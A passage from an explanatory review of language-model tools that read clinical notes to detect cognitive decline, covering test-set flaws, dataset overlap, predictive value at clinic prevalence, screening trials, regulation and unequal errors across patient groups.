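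Removing diagnostic words from the notes makes a better test, but other strong clues can remain, such as a low score on a memory test or a move to a care home. Using only notes written before diagnosis is better still, but in an intensive-care database the first diagnostic code only shows when a hospital stay led somebody to record the condition, possibly years after it began. AD-BERT started from a known date of MCI diagnosis and reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.77 when it forecast Alzheimer's disease six months ahead. The tasks differ, but that result makes 96.8% accuracy from intensive-care notes hard to believe.

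Other figures in the paper conflict. The text-only model's accuracy is 98.9% in one place and 95.4% in another. For a second database, MIMIC-IV, the paper gives the accuracy as about 97.2% in the text and 99.999% in a table, and the number of patients as 5,200 in one passage and 180 in another. It also lists each group's average hippocampal volume and amyloid and tau levels, which intensive-care units do not normally measure.

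Fatima and colleagues write that their scores reflect agreement with recorded labels and documentation habits, not patients' true cognitive state, and that the findings are "hypothesis-generating". They call for tests against clinician-confirmed diagnoses in patients outside intensive care. However, their conclusion calls the system a "clinically deployable tool".

Better labels come from a source outside the model's input, such as a cognitive test given for the study. Researchers who have only diagnosis codes can limit the input to notes written before the first recorded sign of decline, instead of before the first code. They can also read the notes behind a sample of the model's correct answers to see what evidence the text contained.

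### One hospital under two names

Fatima and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III and describe their test on MIMIC-IV as external validation, meaning a test on data from somewhere else. Both databases come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019.

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*). Some people in the "external" test may therefore have been in the training data. Fatima and colleagues used hashed identifiers to confirm that no patient appeared in more than one of their sets. Such a check cannot find patients shared between the two databases, because patients have new numbers and differently shifted dates in MIMIC-IV.

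Johnson and colleagues, who maintain the databases, offer a version of MIMIC-III without the overlap with MIMIC-IV. They kept only stays recorded in the software the hospital used until 2008, then removed 6,636 people who also had a stay in that database. The remaining group has an unusually high death rate, because people who survived were more likely to come back after 2008 and so to be removed.

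Some researchers take this precaution. *Lactate as a predictive biomarker and therapeutic target*, a study of kidney injury after heart surgery, developed a model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on MIMIC-III patients from 2001 to 2008, after excluding everyone who appeared in both. This avoids shared patients, but the test still uses earlier patients from the same hospital, so it cannot show how a model performs with another hospital's templates, abbreviations and habits.

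### Moving to another hospital

The classifiers of documented decline from Mass General Brigham have a similar limit, because Wang and colleagues in 2021, Du and colleagues, and Guan and colleagues all trained and tested within that hospital group. The 2021 paper warns that other hospitals might have to retrain the model because they document care differently. Even within the group, the agentic workflow's sensitivity fell from 91% on the patients used to refine its prompt to 62% on new patients.

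The closest evidence on how GatorTron, the model inside CD-Tron, performs on notes from unfamiliar hospitals comes from a different task. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GatorTron and three other clinical models to mark every problem, test and treatment in a note. They trained the models on a public set of US notes, then tested them on notes from a network of cancer hospitals in Pakistan. Six clinicians had labelled 200 Pakistani notes, one per patient. The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on 120 of these notes and tested them on 60 others. The table gives F1 scores.

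| Model | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Trained and tested in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

GatorTron lost 26 points, more than any other model, even though it was pretrained on a huge collection of Florida notes. Training on just 120 local notes recovered most of the loss, but the benefit did not extend to the US notes, where the GatorTron fine-tuned in Pakistan scored only 0.42.

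Part of the fall in score may come from the labels, because different teams labelled the US and Pakistani notes. A model loses points if it learned one team's rules about where a medical term begins and ends. A Pakistani cancer hospital also differs from a US hospital more than two US hospitals differ from each other, so a model trained in Boston would probably lose fewer points in Chicago.

By contrast, the score for GPT-3.5, which the researchers used without fine-tuning, rose from 0.77 on the US notes to 0.91 on the notes from Pakistan. This is weak evidence that general models transfer better to new settings, because the researchers seem to have scored GPT-3.5 by a different method from the other models. Its recall and accuracy are identical in every one of these tests, which is what one kind of averaging over all words produces, whereas the other models' recall and accuracy differ.

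Models for related conditions also tend to perform worse on outside data, though the drop is usually smaller. In *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of published models, eight of the 11 studies that reported an AUROC on outside data had a lower one there than on their own data. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care*, one model for older intensive-care patients fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on a second database. The same review describes delirium software that performed well after retraining on local data, but leaves open whether a health system can maintain the staff, data quality and oversight to repeat this.

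A hospital that wants to adopt a classifier therefore needs a labelled sample of its own notes to measure how much performance drops and, if necessary, to reduce the drop by fine-tuning. The Pakistani study suggests that the training set can be small, but the test set has to be large because positives are rare and a reliable estimate of sensitivity takes nearly 200 of them.

### What reporting standards can do

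Journals ask researchers to follow checklists so that readers can find such faults. The main one for prediction models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Individual Prognosis or Diagnosis), published in 2015. Wang and colleagues (2021) and Du and colleagues both state that they followed it.

Following TRIPOD probably helped to make the faults in the data visible, though it did not prevent them. The 2021 paper gives the number of patients in each set and in total, so readers can calculate the overlap by subtraction. Du and colleagues discuss the overlap and state that they did not prepare or register a study protocol, a plan written before the analysis. Without one, readers cannot tell which comparisons the researchers intended from the start.

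Two newer versions fit this field better. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, replaces the 2015 list and covers machine learning. Its items include how researchers divided the data, chose the sample size, assessed the outcome and addressed fairness between groups. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, is for studies of large language models, and its items include the exact model version, the prompts, the settings and how people labelled the data. A reviewer using such a list could have noticed that the CD-Tron paper doesn't give the model's size.

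Both standards cover reporting rather than study quality, so a study can meet every item and still test its model on the patients it trained on, as long as the report discloses this.

### A checklist for reading a test score

- **Patients.** Add the number of patients in the training and test sets. If the sum exceeds the total in the study, some patients are in both.
- **Healthy people.** Look for a group who stayed well, chosen from the same clinics and years as the cases.
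- **Simple rivals.** Compare the model with a word search, and with a program that gives everyone the most common answer.
- **Positive cases.** Find the number of true cases in the test set and work out the interval for sensitivity. With fewer than 100, a lead of a few points over another model may be luck.
- **Source of the labels.** Check whether the person or code that supplied the answer relied on the text the model reads.
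- **Timing.** For a forecast, check whether the notes stop before the first sign of decline or only before the diagnosis code.
- **Place.** For an "external" test, check that the hospital is a different one and that no patient could be in both databases.

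## What a flag is worth in a clinic

A doctor who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. Published positive predictive values tend to overstate this, because true cases are usually much rarer in an ordinary clinic than in the studies.

### From test scores to patients

Software flags true cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it flags everyone else at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. PPV is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags:

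PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The agentic workflow from Mass General Brigham had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 98% on new patients. Suppose a clinic runs it on 1,000 people, of whom 5% have a cognitive concern. It finds 31 of the 50 and misses 19. It also flags 2% of the other 950, which is another 19 people. The doctors receive 50 flags, of which 31 are right, so the PPV is 62%. (It matches the sensitivity only by coincidence.)

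| Prevalence | Found, per 1,000 | Missed | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 205 | 125 | 13 | 94% |
| 14% | 87 | 53 | 17 | 83% |
| 5% | 31 | 19 | 19 | 62% |
| 2% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 39% |

The top row matches the patients in the researchers' test of the workflow. The 14% row matches the share of older people with normal test scores whose notes contained a concern in the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. PPV falls because there are fewer true cases to find, while the number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row.

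Which row applies depends on what the clinic is looking for. Undiagnosed dementia is much rarer than a remark about memory, and it becomes more common with age. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that reviews evidence on preventive care, estimates in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) that dementia affects 3.2% of people aged 65 to 74 and 29.3% of those aged 85 or over, including people who already have a diagnosis. The same flag is therefore far more likely to be right for an 88-year-old patient than for a 68-year-old.

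PPV is also very sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. If the 42 patients with a concern made up a third of the workflow's test set, about 85 had none, and two false alarms among them would give the reported specificity of 98%. With 2 errors in 85, the 95% interval for specificity is about 92% to 99.4%. At 5% prevalence, PPV could be anywhere from 29% to 84% across that interval.

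Kistler and colleagues provide a firmer estimate because they tested a list of codes and drugs on a sample from ordinary clinics. At a prevalence of 8.6%, the list had a specificity of 98.1% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 75%.

The absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring. In the 5% example, 19 of the 950 unflagged people have a concern, so going unflagged lowers a patient's probability of having one from 5% to 2%.

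### Choosing a threshold

A flag is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and a clinic can set its threshold accordingly. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is a true case, *B* the benefit of flagging a true case and *H* the harm of flagging someone else. The clinic should flag when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the clinic would accept ten needless memory tests to find one true case, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. If each flag led straight to a specialist, the clinic might accept only two needless referrals per case, and the threshold would rise to 33%.

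This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 9 in 100 patients with a score of 0.09 are cases. Models trained on artificially balanced data are usually miscalibrated for ordinary patients. Suppose half the training patients were cases, but only 5% of the clinic's patients are. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. To correct the score, the clinic multiplies these odds by the odds of being a case in the clinic, 1 to 19, and divides by the odds in training, 1 to 1. This gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%. The correction assumes that cases and non-cases look the same in both places, so researchers still need to check the corrected scores by grouping local patients by score and counting the true cases in each group.

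Rescaling a model's scores does not change the order of patients, so it does not affect the AUROC. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence of good calibration. Clinics that only need a ranking can avoid the calibration problem by flagging a fixed share of patients, such as the 15% with the highest scores, which also keeps the number of flags within what the staff can handle.

Prevalence does not affect sensitivity, so correcting for prevalence cannot repair a fall like the agentic workflow's, from 91% to 62%. If sensitivity falls in a new group, the cases are different (perhaps milder, or described in fewer notes), people labelled them differently, or the threshold is effectively stricter. In TechTarget, the researchers say the fall was expected because the workflow is conservative by design, but a cautious prompt would lower sensitivity in both groups of patients, so it does not explain the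 difference.

### After the flag

The quickest next step is for a doctor or nurse to read the flagged sentence, which takes a minute and catches mistakes such as attributing a wife's dementia to her husband. If the concern looks real, the clinic can offer a short test. In *Enhancing early detection of cognitive impairment in primary care with the TabCAT-BHA*, a study of a tablet test that medical assistants gave in primary care, doctors became more likely to diagnose a cognitive disorder (odds ratio 1.72, interval 1.13 to 2.62).

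A second test removes many wrong flags but misses some true cases. Suppose the 50 cases in the example are people with impairment, and everyone with a flag takes the Mini-Cog, which catches 73% of impaired people in primary care and clears 84% of the others. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, about 23 of the 31 correctly flagged people and 3 of the 19 wrongly flagged people would fail it. PPV would rise from 62% to 88%, but the two steps together would miss 27 of the 50 impaired people.

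Many patients then decline a diagnostic assessment. IU-CHOICE, an Indiana trial of 4,005 people, compared screening by short tests with no screening. Two thirds of those who tested positive declined the assessment. At that rate, about eight of the 50 impaired people would be assessed.

Patients who accept an assessment usually have blood tests for treatable causes and often a brain scan. The memory clinic at Eskenazi Health, a public health system in Indianapolis, also interviews a relative and does detailed cognitive testing. Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease come later, because a software flag does not count as a sign or symptom until a doctor has confirmed it. These tests also do not detect other causes of dementia.

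Patients are more likely to complete these steps when they get extra help. *An innovative health systems approach to support early detection of cognitive impairment* (Brosch, Summanwar and Fowler, 2025) describes a "brain health navigator" who sees patients after an abnormal test. Patients who saw the navigator had more blood tests, scans and referrals than those who did not, though people willing to attend may also be more willing to have tests.

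Dementia diagnoses are often delayed even without software. The Connecticut outpatients described earlier waited a median of 342 days between a first recorded memory complaint and a diagnosis. Wrong flags could lengthen the queue, since a health system that screened 10,000 people at 5% prevalence would have to deal with 190 wrong flags.

### Harms of a wrong or unwanted flag

Researchers know little about how wrong flags affect patients. In the Task Force's review, some studies found more stress and depression among people who knew they had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment, and others found no link. IU-CHOICE found no difference in depression or anxiety between screened and unscreened people over a year. Nicole Fowler, who led that trial, says in Medical Xpress (2023) that early detection "causes no harm, as measured by patient distress".

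The trial is weaker evidence than that suggests. Of the people assessed for eligibility, 38% refused to take part, some probably because the subject frightened them. At 12 months, 42% of the quality-of-life data was missing. Even without these gaps, an average over everyone screened would barely change if the few people who received a wrong result were distressed.

Even a correct flag can be unwelcome. A man who saw his doctor about blood pressure did not ask anyone to look for dementia. If he has mild cognitive impairment (MCI), he may get better without treatment. Between 10% and 40% of people with MCI return to normal cognition within about four to five years, though one review found that 32% develop dementia within five. Cholinesterase inhibitors, the older dementia drugs, can cause a slow heartbeat and falls. In four trials, neither the cholinesterase inhibitor donepezil nor memantine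 improved cognition in people with MCI.

The US Preventive Services Task Force's plan for its next review, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), adds loss of insurance, driving privileges and independence to the harms the review will look for. US health insurers cannot turn people away because of an illness, but companies that sell life or long-term care insurance can. California requires doctors to report dementia to health officials, who inform the driver licensing authority. An employer who learns of a diagnosis may doubt whether the person can do the job. A flag alone should not trigger any of this, but if a doctor copies it into a note as "possible cognitive impairment", that phrase can stay in the record for years.

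### Screening or case-finding

In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force found insufficient evidence to weigh the benefits of screening older adults for cognitive impairment against the harms, as it had in 2014. This is not a recommendation for or against screening. The Task Force published its plan for an update in June 2025, and the 2020 statement remains in effect in the meantime. The new review will cover lecanemab and donanemab, which were not yet approved in 2020. The only screening tools it will cover are short tests that staff give to patients, so it will not evaluate software that reads records.

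The 2020 statement applies to people without recognised signs or symptoms. The Task Force does not count it as screening when a doctor follows up a sign that the patient, family or clinician has noticed, however subtle. A model that finds the daughter's remark in a note is closer to ordinary care, because someone has already noticed the problem, while a model that estimates risk from age, diabetes and past strokes is closer to screening. A person who is wrongly flagged when their notes contain no real concern is in effect being screened.

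Supporters of a targeted search argue that it improves the balance of benefit and harm. The team behind the eRADAR risk tool acknowledges that universal screening can cause stigma or distress, and hopes to limit testing to the people most likely to gain from a diagnosis (Apfel, 2022). Lozano's *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment* (2026) adds that people with unrecognised dementia are vulnerable to financial scams, accidents and mistakes with their medicines. According to *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening*, 79% of Americans in a recent survey would want a diagnosis while their symptoms were still minor. Ronald Petersen and Kristine Yaffe argued in Healio (2020) that screening would matter more once drugs could slow the underlying diseases.

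Trials have yet to show the benefit that these reasons suggest. IU-CHOICE found that screening made no difference to quality of life, use of health care or planning for future care, and doctors recorded a dementia diagnosis for 3.4% of screened people and 3.1% of the others. In a Bronx trial of patients who already had cognitive complaints, those who took a short test had 3.43 times the odds of receiving a new diagnosis, further tests, treatment or a referral. These patients resemble those a note-reading model would find, so their result may be the better guide. But the trial did not measure how patients fared afterwards.

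### Trials of flagging from records

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025), from the Regenstrief Institute and Indiana University, reports the largest completed trial of record-based flagging. The trial randomised nine Eskenazi Health clinics with 5,325 patients aged 65 and over who had no recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia. Three clinics continued as usual. In three others, doctors received a message when an algorithm called the Passive Digital Marker flagged a patient as at risk. The last three used the algorithm and also invited patients to complete the ten-question Quick Dementia Rating System online. The messages listed the features behind each result and recommended referral to the memory clinic.

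The passive digital marker algorithm uses diagnoses, prescriptions and notes. Language software first converts the notes into a standard format, according to Clinical Research News' *Pragmatic Trials Testing ‘Passive Digital Marker’ For Detecting Dementia* (2023). Published descriptions of the algorithm mention no transformer, and a newer version uses XGBoost (Boustani, Prince and colleagues, *Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD*, 2025).

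| Clinics | Patients | New MCI or dementia diagnosis within a year | Had a diagnostic assessment | Adjusted odds ratio for a diagnosis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1,724 | 12.4% | 29.0% | comparison group |
| Algorithm | 1,300 | 10.3% | 27.8% | 0.84 (0.63–1.11) |
| Algorithm and questionnaire | 2,301 | 15.4% | 36.7% | 1.31 (1.05–1.64) |

The algorithm alone did not increase diagnoses. Combining it with the questionnaire raised the odds of a new diagnosis by 31%. The Regenstrief Institute reports this as a 31% rise in the rate of new diagnoses, but the rate rose by about 25%, or 30 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The institute also calls the method "zero-cost", which excludes the cost of the assessments that follow.

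It is unclear why the combination worked. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients completed the questionnaire, and 65 of them (13.7%) received a diagnosis. Among the 1,825 who did not complete it, 290 (15.9%) received one. The extra diagnoses therefore did not come from the answers. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have increased doctors' trust in the algorithm. The invitation may also have prompted patients to mention their memory. Each group had only three clinics, so the groups could also have differed from the start, although the researchers found little variation between clinics. The trial had no group that received only the questionnaire.

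Among patients without a completed questionnaire, the algorithm flagged 663 of 1,825, or 36%. Within a year, doctors diagnosed 24.0% of the flagged patients and 11.3% of the rest. Flagged patients were about twice as likely to be diagnosed, but about three quarters of them were not. Some of those may have had undetected impairment.

The trial counted diagnosis codes, so it cannot show whether the diagnoses were correct or whether patients benefited. A patient whose record contains a code may not know about or accept the diagnosis. *Dementia diagnosis underreporting is common and associated with reduced care engagement* (Minhas, 2026) reports that people who did not report a dementia diagnosis that appeared in their insurance claims were less engaged in follow-up care and planning. *Digital detection of dementia (D3)* (Kleiman, Plewes and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned repeat of the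 Indiana trial at the University of Miami that uses the same outcomes.

eRADAR uses only coded data, so it has no language model at all. Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, report early results from Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers selected 4,688 people with high scores and randomised their doctors, so that some patients received an invitation to a "brain health" visit and others had usual care. About 30% of those invited came. Roughly half of them had results that suggested impairment, with possible dementia in 17% at one site and 21% at the other.

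Sascha Dublin, a member of the eRADAR team, says in Lozano's article that half of all people with scores in the top 15% had MCI or dementia, but this figure covers only the minority who attended a visit, who may have come because they were already worried. Nobody with a low score had the same visit, so the results cannot show how much the algorithm added. In the Indianapolis study by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, three quarters of the volunteers had MCI or dementia though no algorithm had selected them, but they had a fuller assessment. The early eRADAR results also do not compare diagnoses with those under usual care. Kaiser Permanente Washington is nevertheless building eRADAR into its record system and plans to evaluate the programme as it runs.

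No randomised trial seems to have tested a transformer that reads clinical notes to detect cognitive decline. Researchers have compared the Massachusetts models only with labels on old records, so the models' effect on diagnoses is unknown. The Indiana result is a reason for caution, because a flag with an explanation and a recommended referral did not by itself change how often doctors made a diagnosis.

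### Rules for the software

In the United States, software that flags patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, work from ordinary medical information and not from images or signals, and let the professional check the basis of each recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly and treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. It relaxed parts of this interpretation in January 2026. A tool that shows the doctor the daughter's sentence and suggests a memory test has a better claim to the exemption than one that shows only a score.

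The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software that shows the reasons for its output. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions usually falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. Hospitals that build a tool for their own use face lighter requirements if they meet certain conditions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

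## Unequal errors between groups of patients

Sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) are averages over all the patients in a test, so a model with good averages can still miss far more cases in one group than in another. It may do worst for people whose decline doctors already overlook.

### How unequal errors arise

One cause of unequal errors is that labels miss more cases in some groups than in others. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people whose memory is declining. Doctors have documented the decline of 80 people in group A but only 50 in group B. A model that finds 90% of the documented cases in each group finds 72 of them in group A and 45 in group B.

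| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with decline | 100 | 100 |
| Decline documented in the notes | 80 | 50 |
| Cases the model finds | 72 | 45 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 72% | 45% |

Researchers who use the notes as their reference standard would report equal sensitivity across patient groups, because they would count missed patients whose decline was not documented as correct negatives. If the model detected one of these patients from an indirect clue, they would count it as a false positive.

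Real records probably contain gaps of this kind. Doctors in Massachusetts documented fewer concerns for patients from deprived areas, as Wang and colleagues found in 2026, although other studies find more impairment there. Diagnosis codes are also uneven. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, compared the codes of 97,403 patients at UCLA Health in Los Angeles with population estimates of the disease:

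| Group | Expected to have Alzheimer's disease | Have a code | Coded share of expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 10% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Non-Hispanic African American | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 14% | 4.3% | 31% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% |

The last column is approximate because the estimates come from studies of other populations. If the estimates hold at UCLA, a model trained on these codes would learn to classify more than two thirds of African American and Hispanic patients with the disease as healthy.

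Errors also arise when the training data contain too few examples of a group. Training minimises the average loss, so a mistake that affects 1% of examples hardly changes it. Testing on only a few examples from that group can also miss the mistake. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, 1.2% of patients were Black and 1.7% preferred a language other than English. If the 500 passages that people checked had the same mix, about six came from Black patients and eight from patients who preferred another language. About 98% of the veterans in *CARE-AD* were men, so its results are weak evidence of how well the system works for women.

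Pretraining is another source of unequal errors. A model trained to predict the words in clinical notes also learns how clinicians tend to describe different groups of patients, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled sections may not remove these patterns.

### What equal performance can mean

Equal sensitivity, which many researchers call equality of opportunity, means the model flags the same share of true cases in each group. Equal positive predictive value (PPV) means a flag is equally likely to be right in each group. Equal calibration means a given score corresponds to the same probability of decline in each group.

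These conditions usually conflict when prevalence differs. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of either 0.6 or 0.1, the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and a clinic flags everyone with 0.6:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 150 |
| People with a score of 0.6 | 200, including 120 cases | 100, including 60 cases |
| People with a score of 0.1 | 800, including 80 cases | 900, including 90 cases |
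| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |

Calibration and PPV are equal across groups, but the model misses more of the cases in group D. To raise sensitivity in group D to 60%, the clinic would have to find 30 more cases among people with a score of 0.1. Only one in ten of those people is a case, so the clinic would have to flag another 300, and PPV would fall to 22.5%.

All three conditions can hold together if the scores have the right distribution in each group. But when prevalence differs between the groups, equal sensitivity and equal PPV rule out equal specificity unless the model makes no mistakes, so the model would wrongly flag a larger share of healthy people in one group than in the other.

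Which fairness condition matters most depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, give priority to sensitivity, because a missed diagnosis is usually worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a short memory test, but less so if it leads straight to a specialist or stays on the patient's record.

### Associations learned from notes

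In a well-known early study of bias in clinical language models, Zhang and colleagues first had SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers, complete a sentence about where a patient who became violent was sent. The model chose "hospital" when the sentence described the patient as white and "prison" when it described the patient as Black. This is a single example, and the model had not yet been trained on clinical notes.

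The researchers then continued SciBERT's pretraining on the intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III. They measured how strongly the model associated eight topics, such as diabetes and addiction, with male or female words. The number of topics that differed significantly between the sexes rose from two before the extra training to seven afterwards, with most of the seven more strongly associated with men. For example, the model linked high blood pressure with men, although the condition is about equally common in both sexes. About 56% of the patients in these data were men, so the associations may simply reflect the mix of patients.

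To test whether such associations affect predictions, the researchers trained classifiers on the model's vectors for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or a diagnosis of pneumonia. The table shows the number of tasks with a significant difference in sensitivity.

| Group | Tasks with a significant gap, of 57 | Of these, tasks in which the group did better |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 13 | 8 |
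| English speakers, compared with others | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 |

With 57 tests, about three would appear significant by chance. The researchers also compared each ethnic and insurance group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes chance findings more likely. The small counts are therefore weak evidence, although many of the ethnic and insurance gaps remained after correction for multiple tests.

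The large gap for Medicare patients could exist without biased language, because these patients are mostly older and sicker, so more of them score above a common threshold, as in group C. This raises sensitivity for Medicare patients but also produces more false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues found in most tasks. Hispanic patients had the opposite pattern, with more missed cases but fewer false alarms. The researchers did not try to separate the effects of language, scarce data and unequal care, and they used billing codes as labels.

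Later work confirmed that the associations exist but did not settle how much harm they do. In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022) examined mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits. They found gender bias in both ClinicalBERT and BioWordVec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The bias was stronger in BioWordVec. Some of the associations contradicted the medical literature.

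Newer models also perform unequally across patient groups. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a graph-based model had the highest AUROC for most groups on notes from MIMIC-IV, but it scored 0.50 for Asian patients, no better than guessing. A fine-tuned Llama model did worse for most groups, but its lowest AUROC for any racial group was 0.564. A hospital that chose by average score would have picked the graph-based model despite its result for Asian patients.

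### Stigmatising language

Some notes contain language that blames or belittles the patient. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found such language in 42.8% to 59.1% of admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. The definition covers both subtle judgements in tone and phrasing and words like "junkie", which helps explain the high figures.

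The use of stigmatising language varies between patient groups, though not always to the disadvantage of minorities. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds of stigmatising language in their notes. They also had slightly higher odds than White patients of language that respected their autonomy (odds ratio 1.19, interval 1.05 to 1.34). Hispanic patients had lower odds than White patients of language that stressed the clinician's power (0.78, interval 0.72 to 0.84).

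Doctors can record a judgement about a patient in place of a symptom of cognitive decline. One doctor may write that a patient "refuses his tablets" and another that a patient "forgets his tablets". Failing memory could explain both, but only the second phrase documents a cognitive concern. If doctors use the first phrase more often for some groups, a model will miss more decline in those groups. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often this happens.

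### Who reports results by group

Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Natural language processing of electronic health records for early detection*, reviewed 18 studies of cognitive decline in notes and found that few had checked whether performance was stable across patient groups. Their table gives no share of non-White patients for five of the 18, including the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues and the GPT-4 study by Du and colleagues. The main text of the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues compares how often patients in each group have a documented concern but does not report accuracy by group.

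Most test sets are also too small to compare error rates between groups. Researchers need about 200 true cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one and 80% in the other. CD-Tron's test set had 69 positive sections in total.

Studies of models that use research data report results by group more often. AD-CARE, which is unrelated to *CARE-AD*, is a language-model system that combines cognitive tests, brain scans and other results to distinguish normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and Alzheimer's disease. In *AD-CARE*, Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 10,303 cases from six collections, and it classified 84.9% correctly. They calculated its accuracy, F1, sensitivity and specificity separately for Asian, Black and White people and for four age bands. The spread between racial groups was 21% to 68% smaller than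 for the comparison language models, and the spread between age bands was 28% to 51% smaller.

These percentages only compare AD-CARE with other models, so they do not show how large the remaining gaps are. Differences by race are also hard to separate from differences by place, because the two Chinese hospital collections each drew on a single racial group and accuracy ranged from 80.4% to 98.8% across the six collections. Hou and colleagues counted repeat visits by the same person as separate cases, and acknowledge that they did not examine education, language or income. In ADNI, the US research project that supplied half the cases, participants with normal cognition averaged 16.6 years of schooling.

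*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) also uses ADNI data, to forecast who will progress from MCI. The largest difference between any two groups in the share of missed cases was 9.2 percentage points. The model missed 18.6% of cases in men and 15.8% in women. The paper finds no significant disparity because the confidence intervals overlap, but some racial groups had fewer than 30 people. If ten people in such a group progressed, each missed case would lower the group's sensitivity by ten percentage points, so even a large gap could go undetected.

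Errors can be false positives as well as missed cases. Pharmacy Times describes a 2023 study by Yuan, Linn and Hubbard in which models tended to wrongly predict that Black people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's disease.

### Language, dialect and education

The clearest recent evidence that errors differ by language background comes from speech-based screening. In *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) trained models on English speakers' answers to a virtual interviewer and tested them on healthy people in the UK. The best models wrongly classed as impaired 13.2% of people who spoke only English (29 of 219) and 33.2% of people who also spoke Somali, Chinese or a South Asian language (67 of 202).

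Speech recognition was not significantly worse for the multilingual speakers, so transcription errors are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap appeared in models that used the words, mainly in memory, fluency and reading tasks, while models that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant difference. Dialect may matter too. The models classed 25% of South Asian participants with a South Yorkshire accent as having dementia, compared with 7% of those with a West Yorkshire accent, though each group had only about 50 people.

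A patient's language and dialect affect a note-reading model through what the clinician writes, because the model does not process the patient's speech. "Struggles to find words" can describe someone speaking a second language or someone with failing memory. Translating the notes may also remove subtle cues, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge of the Korean notes they converted into English for Dementia-R1.

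Education affects both clinical notes and cognitive test scores, and it can lead to opposite errors depending on which of these a model is trained on. People with less schooling discuss memory problems with doctors less often, so a model trained on documented concerns will miss more cases of decline among them. A model trained on test scores with a single cut-off may instead flag too many of these patients and miss decline in highly educated people.

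Education can also affect how well a forecast fits. In *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025), a model explained 43.8% of the variation in one measure of cognitive course among patients with more education and 29.9% among those with less.

### Remedies and their limits

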